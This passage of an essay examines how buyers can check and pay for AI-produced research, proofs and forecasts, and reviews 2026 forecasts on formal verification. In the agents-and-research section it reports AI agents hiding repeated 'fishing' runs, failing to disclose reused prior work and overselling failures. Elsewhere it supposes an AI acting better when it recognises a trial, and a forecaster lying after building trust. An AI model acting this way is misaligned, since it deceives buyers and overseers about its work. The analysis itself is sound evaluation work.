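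Dickson also doubted that AI would help much with modelling the world before it became superintelligent. Jack Clark describes a test that gives some early evidence on this. An AI agent has to work out how a sample of unknown material conducts heat, using a simulator, the results of one experiment and up to four more experiments of its own. The simulator may leave out something real, such as a glued joint in the sample, and the agent isn't told. At default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably with missing physics. A heated sample is much simpler than a human body, but the test does require agents to find the flaws in a model, a skill the critics thought AI lacked.

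The agent must also predict a measurement it isn't allowed to make. Buyers of scientific models could use the same idea by keeping some of their data secret and paying according to how well a model predicts them. The payment would reflect the model's accuracy only under the conditions in those data. A grid model could predict a year of ordinary days perfectly and still be badly wrong about a storm.

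Tegmark has suggested a weaker standard than proof, under which it would be illegal to release human-level AI without a quantitative bound on its risk, as it is for drugs. A drug's safety bound comes from trials. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, since (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* is about 5%. A trial of 3,000 patients can therefore support a bound of one in a thousand. The same calculation could understate the risk of an AI system, which, unlike a drug, might recognise a trial and behave better until it is over.

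### Agents and open-ended research

Biology at least has an outcome to measure, but for much research nobody can state in advance what a good result would be. To get around this, two studies in 2026 gave AI agents problems that people had recently worked on, then compared the results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compared their techniques with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous count that ignores how much its technique slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

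The write-ups are a bigger concern for a buyer than the scores. Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which gave a useless technique more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also barely acknowledged the existing work they had built on. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

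When Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra the task, the model got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. The SDPO paper was probably in its training data. Its output didn't mention the reuse, so a buyer who had ordered a new technique would have unknowingly paid for a partial copy of SDPO.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.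 They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The papers failed because of poor judgement, which nobody would have discovered just by rerunning the code. The agents began with ambitious ideas, dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that the failure of a few signals is no evidence that all signals will fail.

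Experts took days to reach this verdict, even though they had already spent months on the same questions. The team also spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. At the $110 an hour assumed earlier, that analysis would cost more than $11,000, while each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget. An ordinary buyer might skip the logs, but one who feared sabotage would want to read them.

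A buyer could pay for a paper only if a conference accepts it, but conference decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI systems can also write and submit many papers cheaply. If a bad paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a seller who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

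AI reviewers might do better. In Kirgis's study, a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one. An outside AI reviewer was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited its opinion in their final reports. A dishonest seller would choose the most lenient reviewer available.

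Agents do far better when a number settles the outcome. Anthropic had agents work on a problem in which a strong model learns from the answers of a weaker one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed:

(student's result − weak teacher's result) / (best possible result − weak teacher's result).

The best possible result is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the best possible result were 80%, those scores would correspond to about 65% and 79%. A buyer could measure the score on data the seller had never seen and pay on delivery, but Anthropic notes that most AI alignment research can't be graded this way. Prime Intellect found that none of the agents in its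 own scored experiments came up with a fundamentally new method, though that may not matter to a buyer who only wants a higher score.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Wei's argument about training would lead us to expect this gap, because AI companies can train models most easily on work that a computer can score.

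The evidence that AI is weak at open-ended research is thin, though. The two studies cover only three research questions, and newer models have come out since. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI is helping with the research.

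OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests how both findings can be true. By October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models. People still chose most of the research directions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026), some of OpenAI's researchers said that the agents lack "research taste" and that people must review their output closely before scaling it up. Another researcher had no confidence that people would have better ideas than the agents for long.

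That last researcher may well be right, but better research isn't necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's staff can work with an agent all day, notice when it goes wrong and throw away what they don't like, whereas a buyer who pays on delivery sees only the finished work. If agents learn to write excellent papers, they will also be able to write misleading ones that experts take longer to recognize as misleading.

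### When people want to understand the answer

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

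Paying on delivery works best in mathematics, where a sponsor can buy a proof of a conjecture and be almost certain that the conjecture is true. But mathematicians often want a proof because it introduces an idea they can use elsewhere, and Lean's kernel accepts a valid proof of millions of lines whether or not it contains such an idea. This makes no difference to a cryptographer who only needs to know that a statement is true.

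A buyer could order an explanation instead and test it on readers. One group would read the new explanation, another would read the best existing one, and both would try the same unfamiliar problems. Suppose readers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement, the buyer would need about 140 readers in each group. That is practical for a school textbook, but in some areas of mathematics there aren't 280 people who could read the proof. The seller might also write an explanation that prepares readers for the test and teaches them little else.

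### Partial checks, repeated experiments and late payment

Many contributions that a buyer can't check as a whole have parts that are easy to check. If a report recommends a new drug, the buyer can confirm that the cited papers exist, rerun the statistics and have a laboratory test whether the molecule binds to its target. These checks can't show whether the seller left out a failed experiment or asked the wrong question. Passing them isn't a sign that the rest is sound, because a dishonest seller would make the checkable parts perfect. A sensible buyer therefore pays on delivery only what those parts are worth. But then even an honest seller who works for the money has little reason to take care over the parts that nobody pays for.

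Repeating experiments catches invented results and lucky ones. Suppose a training technique is useless, and its score varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. A seller who reports only the best of several runs will, on average, appear to have achieved this much:

| Number of runs | Average apparent gain, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

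The buyer can remove this illusion by doing their own new runs. A single run is still uncertain by a point either way. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it to a quarter of a point takes 16 runs, which costs $16,000 at $1,000 a run. Repeating a five-year medical trial takes another five years. And even perfectly repeatable results may not answer the research question, as Kirgis's study showed.

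Waiting until the outcome is known works best for forecasts. Suppose a seller gives a probability *p* that something will happen, and the buyer later pays 1 − (1 − *p*)^2 dollars if it happens and 1 − *p*^2 dollars if it doesn't. A seller who believes the true probability is *b* expects to receive

1 − *b*(1 − *p*)^2 − (1 − *b*)*p*^2,

which is largest when *p* = *b*. So a seller who wants the money does best by reporting what it really believes.

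A buyer needs many forecasts to tell a good seller from a slightly worse one. If each event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who always says 80% earns on average only one cent more per question than one who always says 70%. The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of eight cents, so the better forecaster's average lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 256 questions. A buyer with one big decision doesn't have 256 similar questions on which to compare sellers.

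Policy advice is even harder to check, because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. An economy that grows after a pension reform might have grown faster without it. A government can sometimes try a policy in randomly chosen towns first, but it can't do that with a treaty or a central bank's interest rate.

Delay also makes the work more expensive to buy. A seller that discounts future payments at 20% a year values $100 in five years at about $40 today, or about $20 if it thinks the buyer has only a 50% chance of paying. An AI system that expects its developer to replace it within months may discount much more steeply.

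A seller of forecasts with unknown motives may care more about something else than the money. It could give honest forecasts for years to build a reputation, then lie about the one decision it cares about and give up the payment. If it has any power over events, it could also make its forecast come true.

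## What has been predicted, and how are the predictions faring?

Forecasts about the cost of formal proofs have mostly turned out too cautious. Those about who will use the proofs are doing less well, and most forecasts about what the proved properties will be worth cannot be judged yet. The three kinds of forecast should be judged separately, because proofs could become almost free while most companies ignore them, and a company that uses them could still prove nothing its customers care about.

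### Early forecasts about mathematics

In 2014 Urban guessed that autoformalization would take 25 years to become usable, an estimate he called conservative. In 2018 he began to expect it much sooner, after neural networks did surprisingly well in a first experiment at translating informal mathematics into formal statements. Systems that formalize whole textbooks arrived about 12 years after his 2014 guess. His own coding agent has formalized much of a topology textbook for about $100.

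Christian Szegedy, then at Google, made the best-known early case for autoformalization in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). People had written few formal proofs by hand, but the ordinary mathematical literature is enormous. A system that learned to translate this literature into formal language would gain new theorems to practise on, and as it got better at proving them, it could translate harder texts. Szegedy expected this reasoning skill to carry over to software. The paper set no deadline, but his own target date for a superhuman AI mathematician was 2029, later brought forward to 2026.

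The forecast of 2026 for solving famous problems was about right. Metz reports that OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in less than a week. The route Szegedy predicted was only partly right. Urban's agent ran on a general-purpose language model, so a good deal of general ability came before autoformalization and made it possible.

Forecasting sites have turned claims like these into questions with deadlines. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, and Manifold's users trade with play money. The questions in the table come from two Metaculus pages, *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* and *When will a computer program be listed as an author* (which also shows forecasts for related questions), and from Manifold's *Which theorems will be officially formally proven in Lean*.

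| Question | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to put arbitrary proofs from the literature into checkable form before 2030? (Metaculus, late 2024) | 85% | Undecided |
| When will an AI system working independently settle a Millennium Prize Problem and a journal publish the result? (Metaculus, early 2025) | March 2034 | AI solved Navier–Stokes, one of these problems, in September 2026, but a journal must also publish the solution |
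| Will someone prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by the end of 2028? (Manifold, spring 2026) | 63% | Claude did so in August 2026 |
| Will someone prove Goldbach's weak conjecture in Lean by the end of 2028? (Manifold, spring 2026) | 24% | Undecided, though agents have formalized Vinogradov's theorem, which covers all sufficiently large odd numbers |

The forecast for Fermat's Last Theorem is the easiest to score. Buzzard's human-led project had funding into 2029, and Claude finished the formalization about three years before that funding was due to end. Under the previous section's payment rule, someone who said 63% would earn 86 cents of a possible dollar, and someone who said 95% would earn almost the whole dollar. The forecast for the Millennium Prize Problem also looks several years too late.

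The 85% forecast may still fail because "arbitrary" is a demanding word. AutoformBot, for example, did far worse on Lie groups than on real analysis. A related Manifold question, based on a test that the AI critic Gary Marcus helped devise, sets a clearer standard. It requires an AI that can formalize at least 75% of the mathematical proofs posted to the preprint server arXiv in 2029.

A judge could settle that question with a random sample of 200 papers, which would usually give a result within about six percentage points of the true share. At Theo's median price of about $1,700 per paper, the sample would cost $340,000 today. The judge would first have to decide whether a proof counts if it assumes cited results as axioms, as most of Theo's proofs did.

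### Kleppmann and Urban on the coming years

Omohundro had already predicted that AI would "soon" build systems with proofs of safety "rapidly and cheaply". On 8 December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that formal verification would probably become mainstream "in the foreseeable future". He gave no deadline or probability, but he could imagine AI fully automating proof writing within a few years.

His argument is mainly economic. For most software, a proof has cost more than the bugs it would prevent. Developers also have too little reason to pay for proofs, because much of the damage from bugs falls on users. Suppose a program's bugs will do $1 million of damage, and the developer bears a tenth of it. The developer will pay at most $100,000 for a proof that prevents all the damage, even though society would benefit from the proof at $500,000. If AI reduces the price to $50,000, the developer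 will buy the proof without any change in the law.

Kleppmann also expects AI to increase demand for formal methods, because it writes code that people would otherwise have to review. He thinks the last obstacle will be cultural, because engineers will take time to realise that these methods have become practical.

The first part of this forecast is proving accurate. In 2026, AI agents proved a cryptographic library correct in 11.4 hours and helped two researchers verify a small operating system. But both projects needed people who knew what to ask for, so Kleppmann's fully automated process doesn't exist yet for software of that size.

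"Mainstream" is harder to score. Manifold's *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?* gives a probability of 17%, but this is weak evidence because only ten people had traded. Kleppmann's "wild guess" was that a few hundred people in the world could write proofs on the scale of seL4's. If there are 30 million programmers and "mainstream" means that a tenth of them use formal verification, the number of users has to grow from about 300 to 3 million. For that 10,000-fold increase to happen between December 2025 and the end of 2030, the number would have to double every four or five months.

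That would be impossible if every user had to learn to write proofs by hand, but AI may make this unnecessary. Millions of programmers could also rely on verified libraries without writing a specification. If that counts as mainstream, Kleppmann's forecast could come true much sooner.

In January 2026 Urban predicted that formalization "may become quite easy and ubiquitous in 2026", whichever proof assistant people use. He reasoned that if a cheap subscription and a simple script could produce 130,000 lines in an obscure proof assistant, almost anyone could do the same in another one. He gave no probability, and the word "may" makes the prediction hard to prove wrong.

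The prediction that formalization would become easy has largely come true. Agents on ordinary subscriptions have since formalized textbooks in Lean and Isabelle, so the choice of proof assistant doesn't seem to matter much. But formalization hasn't become ubiquitous, as was also predicted. Even OpenAI supplied Lean code for only about 45% of the mathematics papers it released in October, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues needed experts to check that the formal statements matched the papers.

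### Jane Street changes its mind

For 25 years Yaron Minsky told people that the trading firm Jane Street wasn't interested in formal methods. In June 2026 he announced that it was building a team to work on them.

Minsky still largely accepts the old view that, outside a few special cases such as hardware design, proofs took too much work to be worthwhile even for the firm's most critical software. AI coding agents have since reduced that work and made the tools usable by more people. Programmers often have a good idea of why a system works but don't know how to express it in a form that a proof assistant accepts. Models can supply those details, although they still need human guidance through a complex proof.

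He thinks the benefits have grown too. Agents are good at reaching the goals they are given, but their code tends to be overcomplicated, with odd bugs, and often breaks rules that the rest of the software depends on, so people spend a lot of time reviewing it. Agents also work better with feedback, and a proof gives stronger feedback than a test. Jane Street has seen this with its type system, a set of rules that lets the compiler reject certain mistakes. Tests find only some data races, in which one thread changes memory while another is using it, but a good type system can rule them all out.

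Minsky hopes to make formal methods as widely useful at Jane Street as advanced type systems are today. He expects some improvements soon and more ambitious ones in a few years, but states no probability. The forecast will come true if the firm's ordinary programmers routinely use proofs. When he wrote, the firm was still early in interviewing people for the team.

We couldn't infer much about other companies from success at Jane Street. The firm controls its own version of the programming language OCaml, so it can change the language to make proofs easier, and its programmers are eager enough for new type-system features to complain when they arrive late. Few employers have either advantage. Jane Street wants proofs mainly to reduce the work of reviewing code from its own agents, and a proof good enough for that may not be good enough for buying software from a possibly malicious seller.

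### Irving's three proofs by the end of 2027

The boldest dated forecasts also come from June 2026. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a probability above 80% to each of these by the end of 2027:

- a proof that the compilers Clang and GCC are correct
- a proof that the Linux kernel is free of memory errors
- a proof that an entire chip is correct.

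He expects AI to write part of the specifications.

Irving's numbers also imply a more than 40% chance that all three forecasts come true. Each has less than a 20% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is less than 60%. If the forecasts were independent, the chance that all three come true would be at least 0.8^3, or 51%. It is probably higher than that, because the same advances in AI would help with all three.

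None of the three predictions has fully come true, and about 13 months remain. The chip is probably the easiest, because whoever attempts the proof can choose the chip. In the early 1990s, a company called Computational Logic proved a small microprocessor correct and had it manufactured. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one formal-methods specialist used many AI agents to attempt a verified stack that reaches down to the hardware. The author doesn't claim that other researchers could do the same.

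A proof about another small processor would satisfy a literal reading of the forecast without showing much progress. A modern phone chip has several processor cores, graphics circuits, shared memory and analogue parts that don't work in ones and zeros. A fairer test would be a proof that covers all the digital circuits in a chip sold in large numbers.

The specification for Linux is harder to write than it looks. Memory errors are much the same in every program, but the kernel controls how memory is assigned, and devices such as network cards can write to memory directly. The specification has to define exactly what each of them may do. Linux also runs on many processor cores at once, whereas the Anthropic and Theorem proofs cover only single-threaded programs.

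Linux is also huge, at about 40 million lines, though most are drivers and no single computer uses them all. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a planned AI-assisted attempt, linked to RAND, to verify about 1,200 of these lines, less than 1/30,000 of the total. They perform the "handshake" that WireGuard, a program for private network connections, uses to set up an encrypted link. Galois regards the project as a stress test and would consider a detailed account of where the tools fall short a useful result.

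The largest AI companies might be able to afford to verify Linux. Verifying the small operating system xv6, which has roughly 10,000 lines, used about $104,000 of computing at metered prices, or about $10 a line. At that rate, Linux would cost $400 million. The true rate could be lower because the xv6 proof covers more than memory errors, or much higher because the parts of a large system interact. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other, while one with 1,000 parts has 499,500.

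The tools may not cope with software of this size either. A verification condition generator reads a program and its specification and works out which statements need proof. If a line of code adds 1 to *x*, and the specification requires *x* to be at most 10 afterwards, the statement to prove is that *x* + 1 ≤ 10 beforehand. Where the program branches, a simple generator copies everything that comes later into both branches, so 30 branches in a row could produce 2^30 copies, or about a billion. Better generators avoid this growth. But in a June 2026 talk, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, said that generating these conditions inside proof assistants "has not scaled so far" in either Rocq or Lean.

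The compilers, GCC and Clang, look hardest to verify. Both almost certainly contain bugs, which somebody would have to fix before proving the compilers correct. A full proof also needs an exact definition of C++, which both compilers translate and whose official standard is well over 1,500 pages of prose.

It would be much easier to prove correct a version that handles only C, with few optimizations, for one kind of processor. An AI system could also build a validator that proves each translation correct. That could give a buyer nearly the same assurance, but the compiler itself would remain unproved. Anyone betting against Irving should first agree on whether either would count.

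The best argument for Irving's forecasts is that cautious forecasts did badly in 2026. Months before Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, Manifold's traders gave a 37% chance that nobody would do it before 2029. But "above 80%" still looks too confident for the compilers, and also for Linux unless a proof of one common configuration counts. The chip forecast seems reasonable, mainly because it doesn't specify which chip.

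### Can Epoch's cost trend be extended to proofs?

Irving's deadline would look more realistic if proofs were getting cheaper as fast as other AI work. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If proofs followed this trend, one that costs *C* today would cost

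*C* / 13^*t*

after *t* years. The price would halve about every three months. Formalizing a typical research paper would fall from $1,700 to about $130 in a year and $10 in two. Verifying Linux at the speculative price of $400 million would cost about $9 million after 18 months.

There is good reason to expect at least some of this fall, because a proof checker makes it safe to use a cheap, unreliable model. A failed attempt wastes only the money spent on it. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a proof is *c*/*p*. A model that costs a twentieth as much as the best one and succeeds a fifth as often produces proofs at a quarter of the price. The same model might be useless for work that nobody can check cheaply.

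But the 13-fold yearly fall is an average. In Epoch's own example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. The average trend would predict at most a 47-fold fall over that time. The cost of a single kind of proof could just as easily fall much more slowly than the average.

The trend also covers only tasks that some model can already do, so it doesn't apply to theorems that no model can prove. When a proof first becomes possible, it usually needs the newest model at full price. Buyers then move on to harder theorems, so the amount they spend per proof may hardly fall. Meta's two textbook projects used successive versions of Claude, and the estimated cost per page was almost the same in both. The second covered many more subjects, so the same pages may have become cheaper, but the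 comparison shows why a customer might not notice a 13-fold fall in price.

Benchmark questions are usually short, but in a long proof project, agents reread their own work, lose track of the plan and wait for the checker. Metz says that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to do mathematics.

The cost of human time limits the fall further. The xv6 agents received 6,058 prompts. If each took an expert one minute, the prompts would have taken about 100 hours and cost $11,000 at the $110 an hour assumed earlier. With $104,000 for computing, the project would have cost $115,000. After a year of Epoch's trend, the computing would cost $8,000 and the whole project $19,000, a sixfold fall. After two years the total would be just under $12,000, nearly all of it for the expert. Better agents will need fewer prompts, but that is a separate forecast that Epoch's trend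 doesn't support.

Epoch's figure is therefore most useful for repeated, well-defined proofs, such as checking each new release of a library against an unchanged specification. It is very little help in predicting when somebody will first prove Clang correct, and no help in estimating the cost of deciding what "correct" should mean.

### Are companies adopting it?

Investors expect demand for automated formal verification. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up &Truth has raised $70 million to develop it, and that another, Harmonic, had earlier raised $295 million. Chipmakers, including Nvidia, are testing Harmonic's agent Aristotle, which can handle code in C and the chip-design language Verilog. Big technology companies remain cautious because of the cost and the long timescales. Apple has verified a cryptographic library, but its engineers have to update it cautiously because the audits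 take so long.

Lean's developers have gone further in their own project, Hex. Lean FRO's staff write the specifications for algebra software, and AI agents write both the programs and the proofs. The results are already competitive with the best unverified software. This is very close to the way of working that Kleppmann predicted, although Lean's developers needed less of a cultural change than almost anyone else to try it.

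Public bodies are also paying for trials. Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes the premise of ARIA's 2026 call for proposals, that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". ARIA-funded teams must build security-critical components fit for real use, with checked proofs of their main properties. If several of those components are in service in a few years, that will be better evidence of adoption than the amount of money raised from investors.

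*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a security research agenda from July, ranks formal verification ninth in importance. It argues that proving even the few properties people can define would leave an AI agent far fewer ways to exploit the systems around it. It forecasts only that AI "may" allow wider use of formal verification at lower cost. RAND consulted 23 experts for a June 2026 report on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, as Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the question.

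So far the evidence supports a forecast of growing use among specialists, but not yet one of mainstream use. However, Kleppmann made his prediction only a year ago, and companies usually take much longer than that to change how they build software.

### What the doubters expect

Few of the doubters now predict that proofs will stay expensive. In *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, von Hippel expects AI to make them so cheap that today's tools will suit a world that disappears within a year or two. People will be able to set "a relentless army of tireless agents" to work on statements such as "Microsoft Word is Immune to ROP Attacks". (In an ROP, or return-oriented programming, attack, an intruder strings together pieces of a program's own code to make it do something harmful.)

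Von Hippel expects specifying old software to remain an enormous problem. The CLEVER results don't refute this, because those AI systems worked from written descriptions of short functions. In a fair test, AI would recover the specification of a program that a bank has used for 20 years and build a replacement that provably meets it. The bank would then run the two side by side through a year of ordinary and unusual business. If its staff found almost no behaviour missing from the replacement, von Hippel would be wrong about that program.

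Chlipala is more optimistic and expects defenders to hold off AI-assisted attackers by regularly regenerating all their code with the latest methods. This approach could fail even if proofs take no effort to produce. Hospitals and factories often can't replace software quickly, because regulators must approve the changes or the machines can't stop. Von Hippel cites such delays as a reason to expect attackers to be ahead for at least a while.

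Other doubters have made claims that are easier to compare with experience. Wilson expects testing to keep finding flaws in verified software, as it has so far. That forecast is compatible with the supporters' forecasts if the flaws always lie outside the proved parts, as they did in CompCert. Andronick and Klein say that no verification system can yet replace human review, which was still true in late 2026, at least for specifications. Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson doubted that proofs about models of living things would establish much about the real ones, and nothing has refuted them.

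All the optimistic forecasts also assume that the proof checkers work. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* contains a wager about this assumption. Lean's developers quickly fixed the bug that let a false proof through in July 2026. Unless someone finds a flaw in the underlying logic, such bugs seem more likely to cause occasional embarrassment than to make the cost forecasts wrong.

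Galois worries instead that proofs in incompatible systems will never combine into a guarantee about a whole product. Counting proofs or lines of proof wouldn't reveal this problem. A better measure would be the number of products with a single specification covering everything from the user's request down to the processor.

The measure would have to be different outside computing. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* lists, among other achievements, an AI-generated body of formal economics 986,000 lines long. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but a finance ministry would still have to find out whether real markets satisfy those assumptions.
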